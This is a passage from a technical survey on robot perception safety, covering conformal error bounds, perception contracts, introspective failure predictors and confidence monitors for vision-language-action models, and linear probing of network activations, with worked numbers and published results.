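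The argument doesn't depend on the network or the shape of the error distribution. A less accurate network gets a wider bound, but the bound still holds 90% of the time. That 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. Coverage varies from one set of 99 to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

Very small miss rates again require a lot of data. A miss rate of one in a thousand requires at least 999 calibration errors, and the 10⁻⁷ rate used for aviation's protection levels would require ten million.

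### Consecutive frames and new behaviour

The proof assumes *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the 100 situations would not change how probable they are. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but the data a robot collects while driving usually aren't.

Successive camera frames are nearly identical, so 99 of them can amount to a single observation. At 30 frames a second, they cover just over three seconds. If the network is wrong by 5 centimetres throughout that time, a 90% error bound computed from those frames will be 5 centimetres. In the next corridor, the error is as likely to be larger as smaller, so the bound will hold about half the time instead of 90% of the time.

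Taking one random frame from each of 99 separate runs solves this problem, but the guarantee then covers only one random frame of a new run. The misses could all fall in the same runs, so that the robot is wrong from start to finish in one run out of ten. An engineer who wants a bound for whole runs can record the largest error in each of the 99 runs and take the 90th smallest of those, which will give a wider bound.

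The other reason is that the robot's actions determine what it sees next. Suppose a person drove the robot down the middle of the corridor during calibration. Using the resulting 32-centimetre bound, the planner calculates that the robot can safely pass closer to a glass door and steers it there, where reflections make the network's estimates worse. The bound was right for the human driver's route, but using it changed the route. Repeating the calibration with the planner in charge gives a new bound, which changes the route again. The engineer can avoid this cycle by fixing the margin first, freezing the complete system and counting failures in fresh runs, where the 3/n rule applies.

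Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021, is one method that does not require exchangeability. It widens the bound after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success. Over a long run, the share of misses approaches the target even if conditions change. But the method requires the true distance after each estimate, which the robot seldom gets, and misses can still come in clusters. Engineers also use conformal thresholds in failure detectors, which the next section covers.

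### Ninety per cent on average, much less in fog

Suppose one calibration image in ten shows fog. The 32-centimetre bound could hold in every clear image and fail in every foggy one, and its coverage would still be 90%. On a foggy morning, the bound would fail all the time without violating the theorem or exchangeability. Statisticians call the average coverage over all situations *marginal* coverage and the coverage in a particular kind of situation *conditional* coverage.

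The engineer can calibrate separately for fog, which takes a dependable way to recognise fog and, for a 90% bound, at least nine errors measured in fog. But errors may be much larger in fog at night than in fog at noon, and each further division needs more data. Dividing all the way down to individual images doesn't work. Statisticians have proved that a method that guaranteed 90% coverage for every possible image, with no assumptions about the data, would often have to return infinitely wide bounds.

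### Perception contracts

None of these bounds is enough to show that the robot is safe. The engineer also has to connect the perception error to the robot's motion, as the stopping rule in the last section did by subtracting e from the estimated distance. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois developed *perception contracts*, which turn this into a general method. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* explains the idea with a speedometer that may be wrong by up to 5 miles per hour. A driver who keeps the reading at least 5 miles per hour below the speed limit will never exceed it.

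Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a contract as a function M that gives, for each true state x, the set M(x) of outputs the perception system may produce. It has to meet two conditions:

- *Conformance*: in every permitted environment, the actual output for state x lies in M(x).
- *Correctness*: the vehicle stays safe if its controller receives any output that the contract allows.

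If correctness and conformance both hold for every state the vehicle can reach, the vehicle is safe. Engineers can prove correctness from the equations of motion and the controller, without analysing the network. Conformance is a claim about the network and its camera, and Li and colleagues establish it by sampling. They say their perception systems are well beyond what neural network verifiers can handle.

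The sampling bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If a share p̂ of n random samples conforms, then with probability 1 − δ the true share is at least

p̂ − √(−ln δ / 2n).

An engineer needs about 15,000 samples to keep this gap to one percentage point with 95% confidence. If 99.5% of them conform, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true share is at least 98.5%. The inequality assumes that the engineer fixed the contract before drawing the samples, but the algorithm in Li and colleagues' paper fits the contract to the same samples. Testing the fitted contract on fresh samples would avoid this problem.

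The proof requires every output during a run to conform, but the test shows only that most outputs do, so 99% conformance per frame doesn't mean that 99% of runs are safe. If 1% of frames violated the contract independently, 63% of 100-frame runs would contain at least one violation. Real violations tend to cluster, so they affect fewer runs, and a single bad frame may not cause a crash.

As before, a high share of conforming samples can hide one bad kind of weather, such as fog. Li and colleagues address this by narrowing the permitted environments. Their algorithm tries to prove safety, and where the proof fails, it refines the contract or removes some environmental conditions until it finds a proof or a counterexample. They applied it to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera from 2,300 metres out. They identified lighting conditions in which the landing was safe, and found that a low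 sun could make it unsafe. An operator could use such a result as a rule for when not to fly.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) replaces the fixed error bound with ranges for the probabilities of different errors. The method then guarantees, with a stated confidence, that the vehicle's probability of being safe is at least a stated value. This guarantee fits the sampled evidence better than a proof that allows no violations.

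### Forty-five unsafe drives

A contract starts from the true state, which a moving vehicle doesn't know. Inverting it gives the set of true states compatible with an output. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learned such sets for a quadcopter's camera system. A controller that used them landed the quadcopter safely on its pad despite the perception errors, while a controller without them failed.

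In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), Miao, Darir and Mitra tested the idea on adaptive cruise control in a driving simulator. One network, YOLO, estimated the distance to the car ahead, and another, LaneNet, estimated the offset from the centre of the lane. Rain and fog increased the errors, and in one scene YOLO failed to detect the car ahead. The team trained a third network to output the set of states that could have produced each estimate. A rule then passed the riskiest state in the set to the controller. For example, if YOLO estimated 20 metres and the set ran from 14 to 23, the controller would act on 14.

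Miao and colleagues collected 45 scenarios in which the original system had become unsafe. With the correction, the car stayed safe in 33 of them (73%) and took only 2.8% longer on average to complete the corrected drives. They link the other 12 to sets that didn't fully conform, meaning that the sets could leave out the true state, which the safety argument assumes they contain.

The 73% measures how often a contract learned from data held in difficult cases. It is not a safety rate for ordinary driving, because the team had selected scenarios that went wrong. The method also covers only the environmental factors that experts thought to include, and Miao and colleagues call its guarantees "semi-formal".

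### How this differs from a covariance

A conformal bound of 32 centimetres describes a population of situations, so the robot reports the same bound whether the wall is in plain view or behind a cloud of steam. A filter's covariance describes the uncertainty at the present moment, so it grows while the rangefinder is blocked and shrinks with the next reading. However, the covariance depends on the motion model and the noise values, whereas the conformal bound depends on exchangeability.

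An engineer can combine them by dividing each calibration error by the standard deviation the filter reported at that moment, then taking the 90th smallest of the 99 ratios. For a consistent filter with Gaussian errors, that ratio is about 1.6. For the robot with the bad rangefinder, which reported a standard deviation of 0.89 metres when the true value was 2.43, it is about 4.5. Multiplying the reported standard deviation by 4.5 gives an error bound of 4 metres, which holds 90% of the time even though the covariance is wrong.

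Like the NEES, this calibration uses independently measured positions, so it would also reveal the wrong floor plan. But if the rangefinder deteriorates after calibration, the multiplier stays the same and the bound fails without warning. The filter's innovation test could still detect the problem.

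## Self-assessment: predicting one's own errors

A 90% error bound can fail throughout a foggy morning, so a robot that should slow down in fog needs a way to tell when its current estimates are unreliable. A Kalman filter can use its innovations, the differences between actual and predicted measurements, for this. For trained networks, roboticists usually add separate software designed to predict when the network is wrong.

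### Introspective perception and its neighbours

Robotics researchers call a robot's ability to predict its own perception errors "introspective perception". *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the ability to predict when the perception module will be unreliable, and to respond.

Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, give a mathematical version. A perception function F takes sensor data z, and sometimes the earlier outputs y of other modules, and returns an estimate of the true state x:

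F(z, y) = x + error, where the error follows a distribution φ(z, y).

The *introspection function* takes the same inputs, z and y, and predicts φ. In the corridor, the network might estimate 13.7 metres from a clear image and the same distance from one full of glare. The introspection function might predict errors of a few centimetres for the clear image and a 30% chance of an error greater than a metre for the image with glare.

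According to *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2022), the definition used in early work only required a system to predict that its output would contain errors. Later work also required the system to tie the predicted error to a region of the sensor data, such as the patch of an image where the depth is wrong.

Self-assessment, the ability to predict one's own errors, is easy to confuse with accuracy, calibration or novelty detection. An accurate robot is seldom wrong, but may give no sign when it is. A robot that completes 90% of its runs and forecasts "90% success" before each one is perfectly calibrated, but its forecast is the same for the runs that fail as for those that succeed. A novelty detector flags inputs that differ from the training data. It would flag a freshly painted corridor even if the network works well there, and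 ignore fog that was common in training but always gave poor estimates. Daftry and colleagues want their predictor to catch these familiar but difficult images too.

The AUROC is a common measure of how well a risk score separates failures from successes. It is the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, while random guessing and the constant 90% forecast both give 0.5.

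### Where a learned system gets its alarm

A filter can detect possible errors by comparing its predicted measurement with the actual one. A network that outputs only a distance makes no such prediction, so engineers have to find another sign of error.

One option is an *ensemble*, in which engineers train several copies of the network from different random starting weights and compare their answers. Three copies that estimate 13.6, 13.7 and 13.8 metres agree, but if they estimate 9, 14 and 20 metres, at least two are badly wrong. *Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one network, which processes the same image several times, each time with different randomly chosen units switched off.

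For both methods, Rabiee and Biswas compute the variance as

σ² + the variance of the individual answers,

where σ² is a fixed allowance for errors that the copies share. The engineer has to set σ², because disagreement can't reveal a shared error. If all the copies learned from images without glass walls, they may all look through the glass and agree on the distance to the bookcase behind it.

Networks that choose among discrete options also output a probability for each option. The *entropy* of these probabilities,

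H = −Σ p log₂ p,

measures how spread out they are. With four options, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.24 bits, and four equal probabilities give 2 bits. High entropy doesn't always mean trouble, since passing a person on the left may be as good as passing on the right. A network can also be confidently wrong, which gives low entropy.

The remaining option is a *failure predictor*, a second network trained on the first one's recorded errors. It can work from the raw sensor data alone, so it needs no access to the first network's internals and can also predict the errors of hand-written software.

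### A drone that learned to distrust its camera

Daftry and colleagues built a failure predictor for a small drone that flew through dense forest. The drone's vision software estimated depth from a single forward camera. Its planner used these estimates to choose among 78 trajectories, each 5 metres long, so a wrong depth map could send the drone into a tree.

To collect labels, the team mounted a stereo camera beside the single camera and ran both systems during the same flights. They treated the stereo result as ground truth and computed, for each image, the share of trajectories that the single-camera system correctly judged clear or blocked. They collected 60,000 images in summer and winter and trained the predictor on 50,000 of them. The predictor received the current image and the apparent motion between recent images, and output an unreliability score between 0 and 1.

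When the score exceeded 0.5, the drone stopped following its planner. For three seconds it moved sideways, up or down without turning, which gave the camera a different view. The team designed these manoeuvres by hand because they knew that fast rotation and bad exposure confused the vision software.

With this system, the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average, or about 11 minutes at its speed of 1.5 metres per second, before the pilot had to prevent a crash. It flew further with the predictor than without it, and the difference was larger where the trees were closer together. The flights tested the predictor and the manoeuvres together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

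Daftry and colleagues also tested the predictor on its own. They ranked test images by the variance that the vision software already computed for its depth estimates and, separately, by the learned score, discarding the least reliable images first. The learned score was better at removing images with large depth errors, although the predictor used no information about how the software worked. They repeated the test with two other depth estimators. For the one with the largest errors, its own confidence measure did little better than chance, perhaps because an unreliable estimator also produces unreliable confidence measures.

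### Labels from a second sensor or a later estimate

People can't label millions of depth errors by hand, so Rabiee and Biswas let the robot label its own data in two ways. It can compare its estimate with that of a better sensor, which only a few robots in a fleet need to carry. Or it can compare an estimate with a later one of the same quantity, assuming that more data has made the later one more accurate.

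They used the second method on ORB-SLAM, a popular visual SLAM program. ORB-SLAM matches features in each image to points on its map. Once it has refined the map, it can calculate where each point should have appeared in an earlier image and how far the matched feature was from that position. The team used these errors as training labels only where the camera's estimated motion agreed with the estimate from a lidar-based SLAM system. A network then learned to predict from an image which regions would produce bad matches, and the SLAM back end gave less weight to features in those regions.

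In effect, the network replaces one fixed noise value with a different value for each feature. It learned to assign higher noise values to features from reflections, glare, pedestrians and the robot's own moving shadow, although nobody had listed these as causes of error.

The team drove a wheeled robot more than 7 kilometres around a university campus. With the new version, the average distance between tracking failures rose from 357 to 621 metres, and the error in estimated movement fell from 9.2% to 5.9%. In a driving simulator, the distance between failures rose from 313 to 450 metres. On KITTI, a standard driving dataset with few such difficulties, both versions had an average error of 0.77%. In two simulated drives with fast turns, the new version lost track more often, because it rejected doubtful features and found too few others to replace them.

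Rabiee and colleagues also used predicted errors to choose routes. Their planner stores a failure probability for every stretch of its map and updates it each time the robot drives there. With L(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), the rule is

L(new) = L(old) + L(predicted from the image) − L(initial).

The robot can therefore learn to avoid a stretch without having an accident there first. Rabiee and colleagues report over 80% fewer navigation failures than with planners that learn only from past failures.

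The rule treats every image as new evidence, even when it may not be. Suppose the initial probability is 1% and the predictor gives 20% for a corridor with a glass wall. The stored probability is 20% after one pass but 86% after a second, even if the two images are identical. If the predictor misses the glass and gives 0.1%, two passes lower the stored probability to 0.01%. If the predictor keeps making the same mistake, the planner becomes more confident in it with each visit, until a failure corrects the estimate.

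### Most alarms are false when failures are rare

Suppose the corridor robot makes 10,000 runs and fails in 1% of them. Its monitor detects 90% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of the good runs. The monitor raises 90 real alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are real.

Such a monitor can still be useful. Of the 9,415 runs without an alarm, only 10 fail (about 0.1%). Five or six false alarms for each real one may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the robot stop and look again, but a technician called to every alarm may soon start to ignore them. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise the share of real alarms to 65%, while detecting every failure instead of 90% would raise it only to 17%.

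Rabiee and Biswas found the same effect. They tested GA-Net, a network that estimates depth from stereo images, in simulated driving and counted a pixel as a failure if its depth was off by more than a metre. They compared a small introspection network with an ensemble of three GA-Nets and with dropout over three passes. They trained all of them in a simulated city, then tested them on new drives in that city and in a neighbourhood that was not in the training data.

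The published precision and recall figures appear to be averages over failed and correct pixels. The approximate rates behind those averages can be calculated:

| Method | Test area | Failures detected | False alarms among correct pixels | Flagged pixels that were real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection network | City | 80% | 5% | 27% |
| Ensemble | City | 74% | 4% | 33% |
| Dropout | City | 67% | 7% | 19% |
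| Introspection network | New neighbourhood | 74% | 11% | 25% |
| Ensemble | New neighbourhood | 72% | 6% | 36% |
| Dropout | New neighbourhood | 72% | 9% | 28% |

By the same calculation, about 2.5% of pixels failed in the city and 5% in the neighbourhood. Because failures were so rare, most of the pixels each method flagged were actually correct, even though it flagged only a small share of all correct pixels.

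The ensemble raised fewer false alarms than the introspection network but took 245 milliseconds per image instead of 17 and used 13 times as much memory. Both the ensemble and dropout also depended on a well-chosen σ². With σ² untuned, dropout flagged almost nothing.

### Asking a VLA whether it will succeed

Failure is harder to define for a VLA. A robot arm may drift off course for several seconds before it misses a cup, so researchers label either individual steps or whole attempts.

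In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) used π0-FAST, a VLA that outputs its actions as a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible token. For each token, they recorded the entropy, the negative log probability of the chosen token, and two measures meant to separate ambiguous situations from gaps in the model's knowledge. They then used a transformer with about 300,000 weights to determine from these numbers, at every step, whether the robot should ask for help.

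An xArm7 robot arm in a toy kitchen had to lift a carrot, lift an eggplant, put corn in a pot and put the pot in a sink. The team recorded 160 attempts and marked each step as needing help if the proposed action didn't advance the task. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective.

In familiar scenes, the monitor detected 78% of the steps that needed help, and 80% of its requests were justified. Its F1 score, which combines the two rates, was 0.78. The team then recorded 469 attempts at the same tasks with objects moved, turned or replaced by unfamiliar ones. Detection fell to 43% and the F1 score to 0.53.

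The published averages imply that about 27% of steps needed help in the familiar scenes and 43% in the changed ones. A monitor that asked for help at every step would therefore have scored about 0.43 in the familiar scenes, far below INSIGHT, but about 0.60 in the changed ones, above INSIGHT. The share of requests that were justified, 80%, also depends on how often the robot needs help. The averages imply a false-alarm rate of about 7% in the familiar scenes. At that rate, if only 1% of steps needed help, about one request in ten would be justified.

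The type of training label affected how often and how early the monitor raised alarms. The version trained on labelled steps raised 0.7 alarms per successful attempt and 7 per failed one, with the first alarm after about six steps. A version trained only on whether each attempt succeeded raised 0.1 alarms per successful attempt and 1.6 per failed one, and its first alarm came about two steps later.

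Karli and colleagues also tested their monitors on a different copy of π0-FAST that performed other tasks in a simulator, using the outcomes of whole attempts as labels. The monitor trained on labelled steps from the familiar kitchen scenes scored 0.51. Adding the changed scenes to its training raised the score to 0.75, though results varied a lot between repeats. A monitor trained in the simulator reached 0.92. Some of what the monitor learns therefore carries over to new tasks, provided its training was varied enough.

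### Confidence without action probabilities

INSIGHT can't run on π0.5 because flow matching produces continuous movements without token probabilities. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the network's internal activations to estimate how common the current situation was in successful demonstrations.

VLAConf estimates how often each situation occurs in the demonstrations. Each moment in the demonstrations gets its own random list of +1s and −1s, and a small network learns to output that list from the activations and the step number. Because the lists have no pattern to learn, the best the network can do for a situation that occurs n times is to output the average of its n lists. The mean square of that average is about 1/n, so a situation that occurred once scores about 1, and one that occurred 100 times scores about 0.01. VLAConf averages the scores so far and converts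 the result to a probability of success, using two numbers fitted to labelled successes and failures.

This is novelty detection with a calibration step added. It works to the extent that unfamiliar situations are also the ones in which the robot tends to fail.

In LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks, π0.5 succeeded in about 91% of attempts. A constant forecast of the average success rate had a calibration error of only 0.017, compared with 0.062 for VLAConf, so anyone choosing a monitor by calibration error alone would have picked the constant forecast. But that forecast gives every attempt the same score and cannot distinguish successes from failures. Its AUROC was 0.5, compared with 0.876 for VLAConf and 0.731 for a simple classifier trained directly on the activations.

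Huang and colleagues also tested whether acting on an alarm helps. In 300 simulated attempts, the robot succeeded 88.7% of the time without help. When an expert controller briefly took over in the 10% of attempts that VLAConf rated riskiest, success rose to 94.7%, compared with 89.7% when the expert stepped in at random in 9% of them. But the team selected the attempts after seeing each one in full, which a working robot can't do. When the expert helped more often, calling it at a fixed time worked better than using VLAConf. The fixed-time method reached 94.0% with help in 27% of attempts, while VLAConf reached 92.0% with help in 30%.

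The results on a real robot are weaker. A Franka arm made 151 attempts at placing a cup, putting a toy duck in a cooker and folding a towel. Huang and colleagues report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. VLAConf scored 0.053, 0.155 and 0.271 on these tasks, respectively. Always forecasting each task's success rate over these attempts would have scored 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. Those rates were known only after the attempts, but the scores still give no evidence that VLAConf could predict which real attempts would fail.

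For simulated tasks with changed objects, lighting or camera positions, the team refitted the two calibration numbers on labelled attempts from each new set. The probabilities were again good on average, but a robot that meets new conditions for the first time has no labelled attempts to refit on. Under some changes, a few attempts that failed despite high confidence also worsened the scores.

SAFE, which Qiao Gu and colleagues published in 2025, also reads internal activations but learns from both failed and successful attempts. Huang and colleagues describe its main finding as evidence that a VLA's activations contain signs of success and failure that are common to different tasks. Gu and colleagues therefore tested SAFE on tasks left out of its training.

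Another approach slightly changes the input and checks whether the output stays the same. ConfidenceVLA, by Thomas Zollo and Richard Zemel, rephrases the instruction several times and averages the resulting action probabilities. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, it took 713 milliseconds per query, compared with 65 milliseconds for VLAConf. It was well calibrated during execution, but mostly because its forecasts stayed close to the average success rate.

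### Training the VLA to doubt itself

A VLA's own action probabilities can be misleading as a warning of failure. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) tested OpenVLA, an open VLA with seven billion weights, on ten simulated household tasks. The model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.449, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so confidence tended to be slightly higher on failed attempts than on successful ones. OpenVLA was trained to imitate demonstrated actions, not to predict whether an attempt would succeed, so its confidence need not be higher when it succeeds.

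Godwin retrained part of the model on pairs of moments, one from a successful attempt and one from a failed attempt at the same task, at about the same point in time. The training loss is

[max(0, 0.2 − c₁ + c₂)]²,

where c₁ is the confidence in the successful attempt and c₂ the confidence in the failed one. The loss is zero once c₁ exceeds c₂ by at least 0.2. If the confidences are 0.9 and 0.8, it is 0.01, which pushes them further apart.

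On 100 new starting positions for the same ten tasks, the retrained model's AUROC rose to 0.739. Task success fell from 58% to 55%, possibly because changing the probabilities also changed which actions the robot chose. A linear classifier on the unchanged model's activations reached 0.644 without changing the robot's behaviour. The difference of about 0.10 had a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.20, so the retrained model may not be better. Unless further tests show a clear advantage for retraining, the separate classifier is the safer choice.

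### When the monitor meets the same fog

These predictors usually learn from the same kind of data as the networks they monitor, so conditions that mislead a network may also mislead its predictor. If neither a drone's depth network nor its failure predictor was trained on images of fog, the network may misjudge depth in fog and the predictor may miss the error.

Rabiee and Biswas reply that the monitor has an easier job, because it only has to detect that an image is too dark to show depth, not work out the depth. This is a good answer when information is visibly missing, but it doesn't help with a clean glass wall, where the image looks like an ordinary open corridor. They accept that their introspection function makes errors on unfamiliar data, and recommend collecting training data wherever the robots work. They also tried an ensemble of three introspection networks in the unseen neighbourhood,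 but it performed about the same as a single network.

The measured losses vary widely. In a neighbourhood new to Rabiee and Biswas's system, detection fell from about 80% to 74% and false alarms doubled. INSIGHT lost almost half its detections in a rearranged toy kitchen. An engineer cannot use either result to predict the loss in a new building.

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras. The agency cited four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Opening an evaluation does not mean the agency has found a defect. One question it set out to answer was whether the system can detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. This question concerns self-assessment rather than accuracy, because a driver can take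 over in fog only if the car detects the problem and gives a warning in time.

### Checks that don't share the training data

A second sensor can make the monitor's errors independent of the network's if it stays on the robot. Daftry and colleagues used their stereo camera to produce labels, and Rabiee and Biswas did the same with a depth camera in another experiment. Once such a sensor is removed, the predictor has only the original camera. A radar that stays on board can measure the distance to a car through fog, even if neither the camera network nor its monitor was trained on such conditions.

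Pasquale Antonante, Heath Nilsen and Luca Carlone organised such comparisons into a *diagnostic graph*, which links a system's modules and their outputs to tests that check whether the outputs agree. For example, if a camera measures the distance to the car ahead as 40 metres, while the radar and the lidar both measure 22, the tests comparing the camera with the other two sensors fail and the test comparing the radar with the lidar passes. If at most one sensor is faulty, it must be the camera.

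Antonante and colleagues prove when a pattern of test results is enough to identify the faulty parts, and they give probabilistic and learned methods for unreliable tests. They tested their monitors on Apollo, Baidu's driving software, by recreating realistic failures in a simulator. The monitors outperformed the baselines, added little computation and detected some faults early enough that the car might have avoided an accident.

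The method depends on the sensors not failing at the same time. If the camera and the radar both reported 40 metres, the same reasoning would wrongly identify the lidar as faulty. Suppose two sensors each miss an obstacle in 1% of cases. If the misses are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 cases. If a tenth of each sensor's misses have a common cause, such as heavy rain, both fail together about once in 1,000.

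Physical limits provide another check that needs no training data. A pedestrian can't move 10 metres between two camera frames, and a robot whose wheels haven't turned can't have moved backwards unless something pushed it. These checks catch only impossible outputs, so they miss a distance that is wrong but plausible.

A diagnostic graph has little to compare in an image-to-action network, but engineers can still check the results of the network's motor commands. If a gripper closes completely when it should be holding a cup, it has missed the cup, however confident the network was. Finger sensors can detect this even in a kitchen that wasn't in the network's training data, but an engineer has to know that the robot should be holding something and how wide a cup is.

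## Inspection of internals: reading the state out of a network

A monitor can stop a robot without revealing how far away the robot's software estimated the wall to be. For the classical corridor robot, an engineer can read this estimate in the log. For an image-to-action network, the engineer may or may not be able to recover the distance from the activations, because a policy need not keep more of the state than its task requires.

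When researchers claim that a network "represents" a distance, they can mean at least four things, and each needs its own experiment.

| Claim | Experiment that would support it |
|---|---|
| The distance can be decoded | A probe recovers it on new runs and clearly beats the controls |
| The network uses it | Changing only the internal distance changes the wheel speed as a real change in distance would |
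| Its uncertainty is represented too | A probe recovers a variance that matches the real errors from moment to moment |
| The reading stays valid under distribution shift | The same probe, without refitting, is still accurate in another building |

### Fitting and testing a probe

The usual tool is a *linear probe*, which is a weighted sum of activations. To build one for the corridor robot, an engineer would:

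1. Drive the robot down the corridor many times, record the activations z of one layer at each moment, and measure the true distance d to the wall with an external sensor.
2. Find the weights w and the constant b that bring w·z + b as close as possible to d, for example by least squares.
3. Freeze w and b, and compare the probe's output with the true distance on new runs.

The score is commonly R², the share of the variation in the true distance that the probe accounts for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always outputs the average scores 0. A probe with a high R² can still make large errors. If the robot's distances are spread evenly between 0 and 20 metres, an R² of 0.95 means a typical error of about 1.3 metres, while the classical robot's estimate had a standard deviation of 9 centimetres.

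A probe can also score well by overfitting. A layer with 2,048 activations gives the probe 2,049 adjustable numbers, generally enough to fit a few hundred camera frames exactly, even with the distances shuffled. The engineer can detect this by testing on new data, but has to hold out whole runs because neighbouring frames of one run are nearly identical. Repeating the procedure with shuffled distances shows what score the probe can reach by chance.

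The distance may also be easy to read from the camera image itself. Probes fitted to the raw pixels, or to a network with random weights, show how much of the result does not depend on training. These controls matter even more for a powerful probe, such as a small neural network, because it may compute the distance itself instead of reading it from the network being probed.

Finally, the probe may have found a different quantity. If the robot always starts at the same place and drives at the same speed, elapsed time determines the distance, so the probe could be reading time instead. The engineer has to vary the speed and check that the probe's output still follows the distance.

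### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained simulated robots without cameras or touch sensors to reach a given point in replicas of real houses. At each step, an agent received the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading, so it didn't have to localize itself, but it had to find a way around walls it couldn't see. Its network had a general-purpose memory with no built-in map, and training rewarded only progress towards the goal and arrival. In houses outside its training set, the agent reached the goal in 95% of attempts.

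A linear probe on the agent's memory detected with 98% accuracy whether the agent's last move had ended in a collision, although no sensor reported collisions. A more powerful decoder reconstructed a rough floor plan of the free space near the agent's path. The area shared by the reconstructed and true plans, divided by the total area they cover together, averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for an untrained network. For two plans of equal size, 32.5% means about half of each overlaps with the other.

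To test whether the memory helps with navigation, the team trained a second agent that started with the first one's final memory and had to make the same trip. Its routes were 85% as efficient as the shortest path, compared with 63% for the first agent. The fairer comparison is with second agents that started with an empty memory or one from an untrained network, and the agent with the inherited memory beat both by 13 percentage points. The inherited memory worked equally well for the return trip, which suggests that it held more than a list of turns.

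The transplant shows that a similar network can learn to use the information. Another test gives evidence that the original agent relies on its memory. The team limited how many past steps the agent could draw on. With only the current step, it almost never reached the goal, and its performance kept improving until the limit reached about 1,000 steps. However, this test removed everything in the older memory, not only the map.

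The map also had gaps. A decoder was worse at recovering the agent's past positions when they were part of a detour into a dead end and back. Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing evidence of a decodable map in agents with a depth camera. They suspect that better sensors allow simpler strategies, in which case their finding of a map may not carry over to household robots with several cameras.

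### Probabilities inside small transformers

A Kalman filter stores a best guess and how likely the alternatives are, so a network that fully replaced it would have to represent both. Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for such probabilities in transformers trained to predict the next symbol in a sequence (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024).

One of their examples is a source that repeats three steps: output 0, output 1, output a random digit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees a 1 should assign probability two thirds to the fixed 1 and one third to the random digit. If another 1 follows, the second must be the random digit, so the next digit will be 0. A set of probabilities like this is a *belief state*. It serves as both a filter's estimate and its covariance, and Bayes' rule updates it after each symbol.

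The main experiment used a source with three hidden states, and the correct beliefs about those states form a fractal when plotted. A linear probe recovered this fractal from 64 activations, even when fitted to 20% of the inputs and tested on the other 80%. When the team shuffled the pairing of beliefs with inputs, the probe put every point in the middle of the plot.

Another source outputs two random digits and then a third that depends on whether they match. Some of its belief states differ but give the same prediction for the next digit. The transformer still represented these states differently. Distances between beliefs in its activations closely followed the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95), but only loosely followed differences in the next-digit predictions (R² = 0.31).

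In that experiment, the probe worked only on all layers together. Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the same task without representing the beliefs linearly. An engineer who tries a linear probe on one layer and finds nothing therefore can't conclude that the information is missing.

These sources had only three to five hidden states, and the team did not test whether the transformers use the decoded beliefs to compute new ones. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) studied networks that learn to choose actions in simulated mazes and mountain paths. As training went on, the networks' memory carried more information about the correct beliefs for variables that mattered to the task, and less about irrelevant ones. Agents whose memory carried more of the relevant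 information also earned more reward, but this correlation doesn't show whether the beliefs caused the better performance.

To test a variance decoded from a camera robot's network, an engineer could dim the lights or cover half the lens and check whether the variance grows in step with the real errors. The normalized estimation error squared (NEES) would work here as it does for a filter. The VLA experiments described below decode single values, with no estimate of their uncertainty.

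### Mug positions in a VLA

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) probes OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, on one simulated task, putting two mugs on two plates. The model outputs eight actions at a time. The team recorded 788 situations from 50 layouts, and in 404 of them they also tried 32 action sequences to see where the mugs would end up. They tested their probes on held-out episodes.

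They decoded both the current positions and the positions after each sequence. For the latter, they used a probe whose weights depend on the actions, so that the same action can have different effects in different situations. The table gives R².

| Quantity | Current value | Value after the actions, from a probe that ignores them | Value after the actions, from a probe that includes them |
|---|---|---|---|
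| White mug, x | 0.777 | 0.671 | 0.767 |
| White mug, y | 0.865 | 0.821 | 0.861 |
| White mug, height | 0.956 | 0.636 | 0.946 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, x | 0.580 | 0.453 | 0.593 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, y | 0.814 | 0.752 | 0.846 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, height | 0.965 | 0.620 | 0.959 |

The activations contain useful information about the mugs and about what an action would do to them, but the decoding accuracy is uneven. An R² of 0.58 leaves a typical error of about 65% of the quantity's standard deviation, compared with about 20% for the heights. Height may be easier to decode because it depends largely on whether the gripper is holding the mug.

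The team then tried *steering*, which means changing the activations and observing what the robot does. The obvious method, pushing the activations in the direction that raises the decoded value, moved the real quantity the wrong way for four of the seven quantities tested. After a push towards "white mug closer to its plate", the mug was typically 11.3 millimetres further from the plate than after an equal push in the opposite direction.

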